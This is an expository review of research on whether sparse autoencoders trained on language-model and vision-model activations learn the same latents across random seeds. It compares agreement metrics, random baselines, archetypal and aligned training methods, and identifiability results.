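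This is a problem for the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model. A complete list might let researchers check safety properties, such as whether a model would ever lie. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activations, and that others may be just as good.

A shared seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of this matching probably depended on the shared seed.

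### Dictionary size, k and training time

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell with more latents or a higher k and rose with longer training. They argue that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption gets worse at lower k and with longer training, and overlap rose under both conditions.

The choice of k can greatly change how many latents are stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the smaller Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each k. They called a latent stable if each of the other two runs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256.

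At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but this does not fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable. A more likely reason is that using 256 latents per input is hardly sparse when the activations at this layer have only 512 entries, so many different dictionaries could reconstruct them well. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on several networks and measured the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. On layer 4 of GPT-2, this share fell from 22% in the smaller dictionary to 9% in the larger one. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%.

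When Gerasimov and colleagues extended sparse autoencoder training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappeared across seeds fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

These studies probably overstate how well SAEs trained by two different researchers would match. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this likely makes the runs easier to match.

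### Reports of higher agreement

Some earlier researchers had found that SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), for example, reported this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier SAEs agreed more because they had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. The number of latents explains little in this case, because Braun and colleagues' SAEs were not much smaller than the ones Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M. They started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 stayed alive in the SAE they examined.

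Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations, and these learned quite different latents with each seed. When they added a loss for reproducing the activations of later layers, the SAEs again learned similar latents across seeds. Apparently, many sets of latents can lead to the same predictions, and requiring the SAE to reproduce activations rules out most of them.

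The main challenge to Paulo and Belrose's conclusion came from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm and average the similarity over all M pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})|$$

Here d′ are the decoder vectors of the second SAE, and π(i) is the partner of latent i. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. Song and colleagues conclude that SAEs can achieve high consistency and that researchers should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

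The average similarity can be 0.82 even when a much smaller share of latents match. If 60 of 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40 have 0.55, the average is 0.79, but only 60% of the latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also requires the encoder vectors to agree.

The settings also differed. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues reported the sparsity setting that gave the highest agreement. On Pythia-160M this was k = 20, the lowest value they tried, in a dictionary half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. From Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, we would expect both the low k and the smaller dictionary to increase overlap. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

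High agreement at low k is not necessarily a good sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments showed that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes features together, and different seeds could mix them in the same way. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 40 features and eight active at a time, the learned dictionary was closest to the true one at k = 8, much worse below that, and only gradually worse above it. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low.

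Agreement also depends on how often a latent fires. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while those that fired more than about 27,000 times per million averaged 0.96. When they asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with the least similar decoder vectors averaged 1.7, and pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, although agreement did not increase steadily with firing frequency. The choice of seed is therefore a greater concern when studying a rare behaviour than when studying something common, such as punctuation.

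Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Under certain conditions, a mathematical theorem guarantees that two TopK SAEs with perfect reconstruction have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. One condition is that the data include a particular set of examples, and the number needed is

$$k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

For k = 20 and the 16,384 latents in Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the theorem requires about 10¹³³ samples, while the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem therefore shows that sparse data can determine a dictionary in principle, but it can't explain the agreement between real SAEs, which Song and colleagues treat as an empirical finding.

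### Do TopK or L1 SAEs agree more?

Researchers have reached opposite answers to this question. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, using the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed most and L1 SAEs least, on two networks:

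| Study | Network | Measure | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | 52% | 81% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Average similarity of pairs | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Average similarity of pairs | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Dead latents probably explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many more dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the L1 score. A dead latent stops learning, so its decoder vector is unlikely to resemble any in another run, yet it counts equally in the average. If 45% of an SAE's latents were dead and had a similarity of 0.1 to their partners, while the live ones had 0.8, the average would be 0.49, close to the L1 score on Pythia-160M. JumpReLU SAEs also fit this explanation, scoring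 0.49 on Pythia-160M, where they had many dead latents, but 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers also chose their settings differently. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with nearly equal sparsity (an L0 of 62 for L1 and 64 for TopK), while Song and colleagues compared the most consistent SAE of each type. On Pythia-160M, their most consistent L1 SAE used the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

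On synthetic data, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features and L1 SAEs scored 0.63. But the team had set k to the true number of active features, while the L1 SAEs had to reach the right sparsity through their penalty. Researchers who study a real language model don't know the right k.

Two mechanisms could make L1 SAEs more stable. First, Paulo and Belrose point out in their ICLR version that TopK is discontinuous. If two latents have values of 4.99 and 5.00 and only one can stay active, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is active, and the reconstruction jumps. This may create more solutions where training can get stuck, each with a different dictionary. Second, the L1 penalty favours some solutions over others that reconstruct equally well, which is also the mechanism behind Delisle and Tan's result with TopK and a small L1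 term.

An L1 penalty probably makes live latents more reproducible, but confirming this would require a comparison that excludes dead latents and matches L0. One drawback of the penalty is that the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

### What unstable latents do

The largest seed experiment is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who used 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64 and 16,384 latents, each trained on layer 7 activations from GPT-2 over 1 billion tokens. They chose one SAE as an anchor and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. A latent's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95, so a latent with counterparts in 57 SAEs has a rate of 0.6.

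The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of this SAE's latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

To test how much each group matters, the researchers set latents to zero and measured explained variance and how well GPT-2 predicted text with the altered reconstruction inserted. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They drew the latents at random and repeated each draw ten times. Removing the stable latents did far more harm on both measures.

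The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, so the unstable latents fired more often in total despite their lower firing rate (4 × 0.18% is 0.72%). Removing them still had less effect. But the comparison did not match activation strength, and some stable latents fire much more strongly than any unstable ones, which accounts for some of the gap.

Unstable latents tended to fire on the surface form of text, such as words that begin with "Tor" or "wr", while stable latents more often had descriptions like "reflexive pronouns" or "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy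 on a test of 100 descriptions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, almost no latents were stable. Yet many still got high description scores, as Bricken and colleagues had found with another randomized model. Checking stability across seeds can therefore reveal latents that owe little to the model's training, which description scores cannot do.

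### Basis ambiguity

A latent can fail to reappear because it was noise or because another run represented the same information with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for much of the instability they found. They call this basis ambiguity. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to make any vector in a space.

Take a two-dimensional example, with two SAEs that each have three latents:

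| | Decoder vector 1 | Decoder vector 2 | Decoder vector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| SAE B | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Both sets of vectors point in three evenly spaced directions, and B's are A's rotated by 60 degrees. Suppose the language model's activation is (0, 1.74). SAE A reconstructs it as 1(1, 0) + 2(−0.5, 0.87), and SAE B reconstructs it as 1(−1, 0) + 2(0.5, 0.87). Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents whose activations sum to 3. If the language model's activations point in all directions equally often, the two SAEs have the same average reconstruction error and sparsity, and therefore the same average loss, so the seed determines which one training finds.

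The highest cosine similarity between a latent of A and a latent of B is 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no latents in common, although they cover the same plane equally well. Describing SAE A's latents as three concepts that the model uses would be arbitrary.

The ambiguity disappears if the model uses three separate features that occur one at a time and point in the directions of SAE A's latents. SAE A then needs one active latent per input, while SAE B needs two, since (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87). Both an L1 penalty and a limit on L0 would favour SAE A. Sparsity can therefore identify features only where the data are sparse in a particular set of directions.

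Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of such ambiguity in GPT-2's SAEs. The decoder vectors of the unstable latents effectively spread over 59–65% of this layer's 768 activation dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally many stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run captured the unstable group in another run nearly as well as the group they came from. A classifier that separated unstable latents from the rest by their decoder vectors also worked about equally well on a different seed. The unstable latents therefore occupied nearly the same region in each run, although the individual latents changed.

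This region still has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so it is a much weaker constraint than the plane in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of basis ambiguity on artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The space these latents covered was still more similar across runs than expected by chance. Basis ambiguity can therefore cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment does not prove that every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way.

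They also pooled the latents of several SAEs from the repeated runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. On SAEBench, its scores rose from 0.656 to 0.673 for sparse probing and from 0.818 to 0.850 for automated interpretability, but fell slightly for SCR and TPP. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

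Some of the pooled latents became less reproducible during the brief training. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction, since training would not be expected to move toward them if they were only noise.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tested whether a single run contains enough information to predict which latents will reappear. For each latent, they computed six statistics:

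- how often it fires;
- its average activation when it fires;
- how much the reconstruction error rises when the latent is set to zero;
- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder bias;
- its neighbor crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same SAE.

They then trained a simple classifier to separate stable latents, which matched in both other runs, from unstable ones, which matched in neither. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. At k = 64 and 1 billion tokens, the classifier scored 0.87 with all six statistics. Crowding alone scored 0.82 and firing frequency alone scored 0.61, so frequency, though linked to stability in Song and colleagues' data, only weakly predicts whether an individual latent is stable.

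Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated latents to be more reproducible, because a crowded region seems to leave a lot of freedom in choosing directions, as the plane in the example above does.

Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired to test whether latents in crowded regions match by accident, since a region full of decoder vectors is likely to have one within the threshold. For stable latents, the activations of the two partners had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latent in the other run had almost no correlation. The matches were therefore genuine, and the correlations were highest in the most crowded regions.

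This counts against a simple version of basis ambiguity, in which unstable latents are the ones with many close neighbours. It does not rule out Gerasimov and colleagues' version, because a group of latents can occupy fewer dimensions overall without any two of them being close together. Lim and colleagues' correlation test also covered only stable latents, so it provides little evidence about unstable ones.

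The classifier works on some other models without retraining. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.82 on Pythia-410M, about as well as classifiers trained on those models directly. On GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.77 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but 0.41, worse than guessing, when they kept the scales from Pythia-70M. It also transferred poorly from early to late training, with a classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens scoring 0.70 at 1 billion. Researchers would therefore have to retrain a few SAEs occasionally to check its predictions, especially for a new kind of SAE, since Lim and colleagues tested only TopK.

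### The training text

Even when two SAEs train on the same text, the choice of text affects how well their latents reproduce. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text is unlike anything the language model was trained on. They therefore had each language model generate training text from an empty prompt. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in seed and counted the latents whose decoder vectors matched one to one with a similarity of at least 0.7.

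For comparison, they used collections of instructions and answers, which the Pythia models had not been trained to handle. On Pythia 2.8B, the two runs shared 29% of latents when trained on self-generated text, 22% with two of the instruction collections, and 13% with a third, FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared about 71% with self-generated text and with the first two instruction collections, and 61% with FLAN.

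The advantage of self-generated text disappeared when Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary web text. On five other models, the share of matched latents differed by at most about 4 percentage points between self-generated text and two large text collections, the Pile and FineWeb, and was never highest for self-generated text. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

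The differences between models were much larger. With the Pile as training text, two runs on GPT-2 shared 54% of latents, and two runs on Llama 3.1 8B shared 11%. Unusual training text can therefore make SAEs less reproducible, but the choice of language model matters more than the choice among ordinary texts. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

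The amount of training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million-token result at much smaller budgets, and several SAEBench scores barely depended on the amount of data. But when a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B was trained on 5 million tokens, 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token SAE, and at 50 million tokens 29% did.

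Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random sample will learn the same latents as one trained on all the data. Besides the same objective and a representative sample, the result requires that training reach the best solution and that this solution be unique, apart from the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to training getting stuck in different places, which would mean that it does not always reach the best solution. Basis ambiguity means that the best solution is not unique, and no amount of data can remove it.

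Even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds would not share all their latents, so 100% is the wrong baseline for the 29%. The 29% does mean that an SAE can reconstruct nearly as well as a reference SAE while sharing fewer than a third of its latents.

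## How agreement between runs is measured, and methods said to improve it

Two runs can get a high agreement score even when the data did little to make them similar. They may have started from the same weights, and some scores are high even for unrelated latents. The main evidence for at least one method of making SAEs more stable did not hold up when researchers checked for these problems.

### Matching latents

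Some studies replace the Hungarian algorithm's one-to-one pairing with mean maximum cosine similarity, which averages each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other run. In the earlier example with two latents per run, this average is (0.90 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.875 for run A's latents and (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85 for run B's, compared with 0.825 under one-to-one pairing.

The nearest-neighbour score is always at least as high as the other score, and the gap grows when many latents share a nearest neighbour. If 100 latents in run A are copies of one latent in run B, the nearest-neighbour rule gives all 100 a similarity of 1, although A has found only one of B's latents. But on Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the two rules gave nearly the same result.

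*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the mean maximum similarity, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count of shared latents. It leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, because they have mostly collapsed during training and, like dead latents, would lower the average.

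Some studies also take the absolute value of each similarity, so a latent can match one that points in the opposite direction. Those two latents represent different things in an SAE with only positive activations.

### What two random dictionaries score

Average similarity needs to be compared with a random baseline, because even random dictionaries score above zero. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, but a latent's nearest neighbour is the most similar of thousands of candidates. With 4,096 random latents, the nearest neighbour has an average similarity of about 0.31 in 128 dimensions and 0.13 in 768. An average of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance in 128 dimensions but more than twice the chance level in 768.

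The null also helps interpret individual matches. Paulo and Belrose's latent for Supreme Court citations had a similarity of 0.10 to its partner in the other run, while the nearest of 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15. A random pair almost never reaches 0.7 in hundreds of dimensions, so counts of latents above that threshold hardly need correcting for chance.

Liu's 2026 ICML workshop paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a formula for the null, the agreement expected between random dictionaries. The formula came within 0.03% of measured values for spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries were still indistinguishable from random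 ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the null.

Liu found the same delay on three Pythia models. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, agreement had seemed to depend on whether the dictionary was larger than a certain multiple of the activations' effective dimension. With enough training, dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective dimension all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the null.

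These multiples of the null are not comparable between networks because the null differs. The 2.44 on the small transformer corresponds to a similarity of 0.73, but a multiple of 4.5 corresponds to a similarity of only 0.5 if the null is 0.11, which is about right for a few thousand latents in 1,024 dimensions. A paper should give both the similarity and the null.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, another 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports the same pattern. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder similarity against a null, agreement of activations on new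 data, and a test with a known answer or a practical task.

Comparisons between pairs of seeds are statistically dependent. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but one unusual SAE would affect eight of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 36 separate experiments would.

These results weaken the case for the common rule of stopping training when reconstruction error flattens, because the dictionary may still depend almost entirely on the seed at that point. They also fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on little data can reconstruct well while sharing few latents with a longer run.

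High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu used resampling to revive dead latents, average similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned. Two runs on the same data may well choose similar inputs when they replace dead latents.

### Archetypal SAEs

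In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for instability and tested it on vision models. Their method draws on archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994, and requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This keeps the decoder vectors within the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all such averages. The constraint is meant to stop them from drifting into regions where the network never produces activations.

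A dataset can contain hundreds of millions of activations, which is too many to average over. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped them into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and used the cluster centres, or centroids. The dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where C holds the centroids, each row of W holds one latent's weights, and Λ is a correction whose size the method limits. Without the correction, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the centroids (4, 0) and (0, 4) give the decoder vector (3, 1).

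On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the relaxed archetypal SAE (the version with Λ) had an average similarity of 0.927 between runs after one-to-one matching, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of variance (89.3% and 89.5%). If the convex-hull constraint caused the difference in similarity, it would make runs with different seeds agree more with almost no loss in explained variance.

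Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that it did not. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each latent's decoder vector starts as the centroid with the same index. K-means gives the same centroids whenever the data and seed are the same. Two runs therefore have identical decoders before training begins, and only their encoders and the order of the data differ.

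Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move toward each other. Only stabilization shows that the data determined the result.

### Which part of the seed changes

A seed can affect the starting weights and the order in which the SAE sees the data. Studies that report "different seeds" have not always varied the same thing:

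| Study | Starting decoder | Order of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different in each run | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Different in each run | Same |
| Fel and colleagues | Same for archetypal SAEs | Different in each run |

Brzozowski and Chung checked Song and colleagues' code and found that it sets the random state for shuffling once, before training the SAEs, and gives each SAE its own seed only for its weights. These studies therefore test how much the initial weights matter, while Fel and colleagues' archetypal comparison mostly tests how much the data order matters. None of the three measures the effect of changing both, as would happen if two laboratories trained SAEs independently.

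The shared seed in Gemma Scope raises the same issue for Balagansky and colleagues (2024), who matched latents across neighbouring layers in a study that Paulo and Belrose questioned. Latent 500 on one layer may have started in the same direction as latent 500 on the next, and training may have moved the two similarly. A researcher could check for this by counting how often matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, or by retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed.

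### Separating the constraint from the starting point

Brzozowski and Chung used the example code that Fel and colleagues published, which trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They then repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. In both experiments, they trained a TopK SAE with random starting weights, an archetypal SAE, an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, and a TopK SAE whose decoder started from the centroids. Distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower is more stable. R² is explained variance.

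| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, starting from centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the same centroids agreed more across runs than archetypal SAEs did and reconstructed better, so the archetypal constraint is not necessary for high agreement. The last two rows are identical because switching off the constraint freezes W and turns Λ into an ordinary decoder that begins at the centroids. They are one experiment implemented twice, so the second row does not independently confirm the first.

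Brzozowski and Chung tracked agreement between runs over 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 20. They measured agreement by the average distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run.

| SAE | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | High | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal, same centroids | 0 | About 0 |
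| Archetypal, random start | About 0.88 | About 0.35 |

The starting distance of 0.88 is almost exactly what we would expect for 4,096 random latents in 768 dimensions. Ordinary TopK SAEs moved much closer together from there than archetypal SAEs did. The archetypal SAEs that began with the same centroids never separated, so we can't tell from their final agreement whether the data would have brought them together.

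This trajectory is stronger evidence against the stability claim than the four-way comparison, because it tests the constraint with different starting points. But it doesn't show that the constraint always slows convergence, because the random-start archetypal SAEs may have begun in a poor place. They started with random weights on the centroids, and averaging many centred centroids gives a vector near the origin. The two experiments also gave different results for the standard archetypal SAE on Pythia-160M, with a final distance of 0.170 in one and about 0 in the other. They used different text, training lengths and distance measures, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

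Brzozowski and Chung used the original settings without tuning them, and they acknowledge that longer training could change the ranking of the methods. Their tests cover one class of images and one layer of one language model. They also used the same centroids for every run, so they did not test whether Fel and colleagues' full procedure is reproducible when each run computes its own centroids from a different k-means seed.

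The audit does not cover Fel and colleagues' other results, such as decoder vectors that lie closer to the directions a classifier uses. The comparisons behind those results also don't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the k-means start, so the k-means start could account for some of the benefit.

### Latents that share a mean

Centering the activations, described earlier as a cure for dead latents, also affects cosine similarity. If every activation lies far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the centroids do too, so their cosine similarity is high. For example, the centroids (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1.

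Brzozowski and Chung found that centering reduced the average similarity between two centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2. The random null discussed above assumes that latents point in all directions equally often, so it is too low for dictionaries that stay near an uncentered mean.

Brzozowski and Chung describe the effect as a bias of 0.30 to 0.36, but that size applies only to unrelated latents. Suppose the shared mean makes up 36% of every decoder vector's squared length, and let c be the similarity between the remaining parts. The measured similarity is then

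$$0.36 + 0.64\,c$$

Unrelated latents (c = 0) score 0.36 instead of 0, while identical latents score 1 either way. If the share is 30%, roughly the DINOv2 figure, a measured similarity of 0.927 would still correspond to a c of about 0.90. By this estimate, the high score for archetypal SAEs came much more from the shared starting point than from the uncentred mean.

The paper's description also differs from its code. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardized each entry of the activations, which normally means subtracting the entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. That would remove the problem. But Brzozowski and Chung found no centering or standardization in the public notebook or its software library, so the notebook's scores come from uncentered activations. The audit does not establish whether the same code produced the published table.

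### Aligned training

The two auditors, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), present their own method in *Aligned Training* as a more successful remedy. It starts from what they call the alignment score, the dot product w·d of a latent's encoder vector w and decoder vector d, which measures how strongly the latent responds to its own contribution. Ignoring biases, the input 5d gives the latent a value of 5 if w·d = 1 and a value of 0 if w·d = 0. Multiplying w by a constant and dividing d by the same constant leaves the score unchanged.

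Across several published SAEs, the scores formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0. Aligned training forces every latent to have a score of 1. The program trains a free vector v for each latent and computes the encoder vector from it:

$$w = v + \frac{1 - v\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

For d = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), v·d = 0.6, so w = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32), and w·d = 1. Requiring w·d = 1 is looser than tying the encoder to the decoder. In the worked example from the start, the tilted encoder vector (1, −1) and the decoder vector (1, 0) also have a dot product of 1, so the encoder can still tilt to avoid firing on overlapping latents.

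Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Standard ReLU SAEs with the smallest dictionary had about 20% dead latents, while aligned ones had almost none. Reconstruction improved at matched sparsity, including in a check with 500 million tokens. On Gemma, aligned TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and k = 20 also agreed more across seeds throughout training.

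The evidence that aligned training improves reconstruction and reduces dead latents is stronger than the evidence that it improves stability. The stability score is the mean maximum cosine similarity, reported without a random baseline. That baseline is the same for both kinds of SAE at the same size, so the comparison can still favor aligned training, but it does not show how far either kind is above chance. Reviving dead latents could also raise the average even if the working latents were no more reproducible.

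Brzozowski and Chung offer a different explanation. They say the constraint removes freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions. But it removes only one degree of freedom from each encoder vector, which has 2,304 entries on Gemma 2 2B, so a large effect on stability from this alone would be surprising.

The alignment score also does not identify good latents by itself. In standard SAEs, its correlation with automated interpretability scores was 0.32. When training fixes the score at 1 for every latent, the score cannot distinguish good latents from bad ones.

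### Same dictionary, different active latents

All these methods compare decoder vectors, but two SAEs can have the same decoder vectors and still use different latents to describe an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs would give approximately the same decoder vectors and the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

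Suppose two SAEs have the same four decoder vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and each can use two latents per input. For the activation (3, 4), one SAE can use the first two latents with values of 3 and 4, and the other can use the last two with values of 1.49 and 3.73. Both reconstruct the input, and their dictionary similarity is exactly 1, but no latent is active in both. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this ambiguity exist. Their theorem allows any continuous encoder, including ones more flexible than the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs, so it doesn't establish how often the ambiguity occurs.

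Two SAEs can also have the same latent activations but different decoder vectors. Delisle and Tan prove that when model activations vary only in strength along one direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these SAEs can have almost unrelated decoder vectors. Suppose the model activations are positive multiples of (1, 0, 0). One SAE can add equal amounts of (0.17, 0.98, 0) and (0.17, −0.98, 0), whose second coordinates cancel. Another can do the same with (0.17, 0, 0.98) and (0.17, 0, −0.98), whose third coordinates cancel. The latents in both SAEs fire on the same inputs with the same values, but no decoder vector in one has a cosine similarity above 0.03 with any in the other. Measuring stability properly therefore requires comparing both decoder vectors and latent activations.

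Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and activations if they meet the following conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
- The decoder vectors that are active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to right angles with one another.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.
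- The activation values within each combination vary enough.

The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The condition on angles rules out the four-vector example, where (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45) have a similarity of 0.89. The classical form of this condition must hold for every possible combination of latents, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. The guarantee therefore covers the distribution the SAE trained on, and it does not establish that the SAE's latents match the network's true features.

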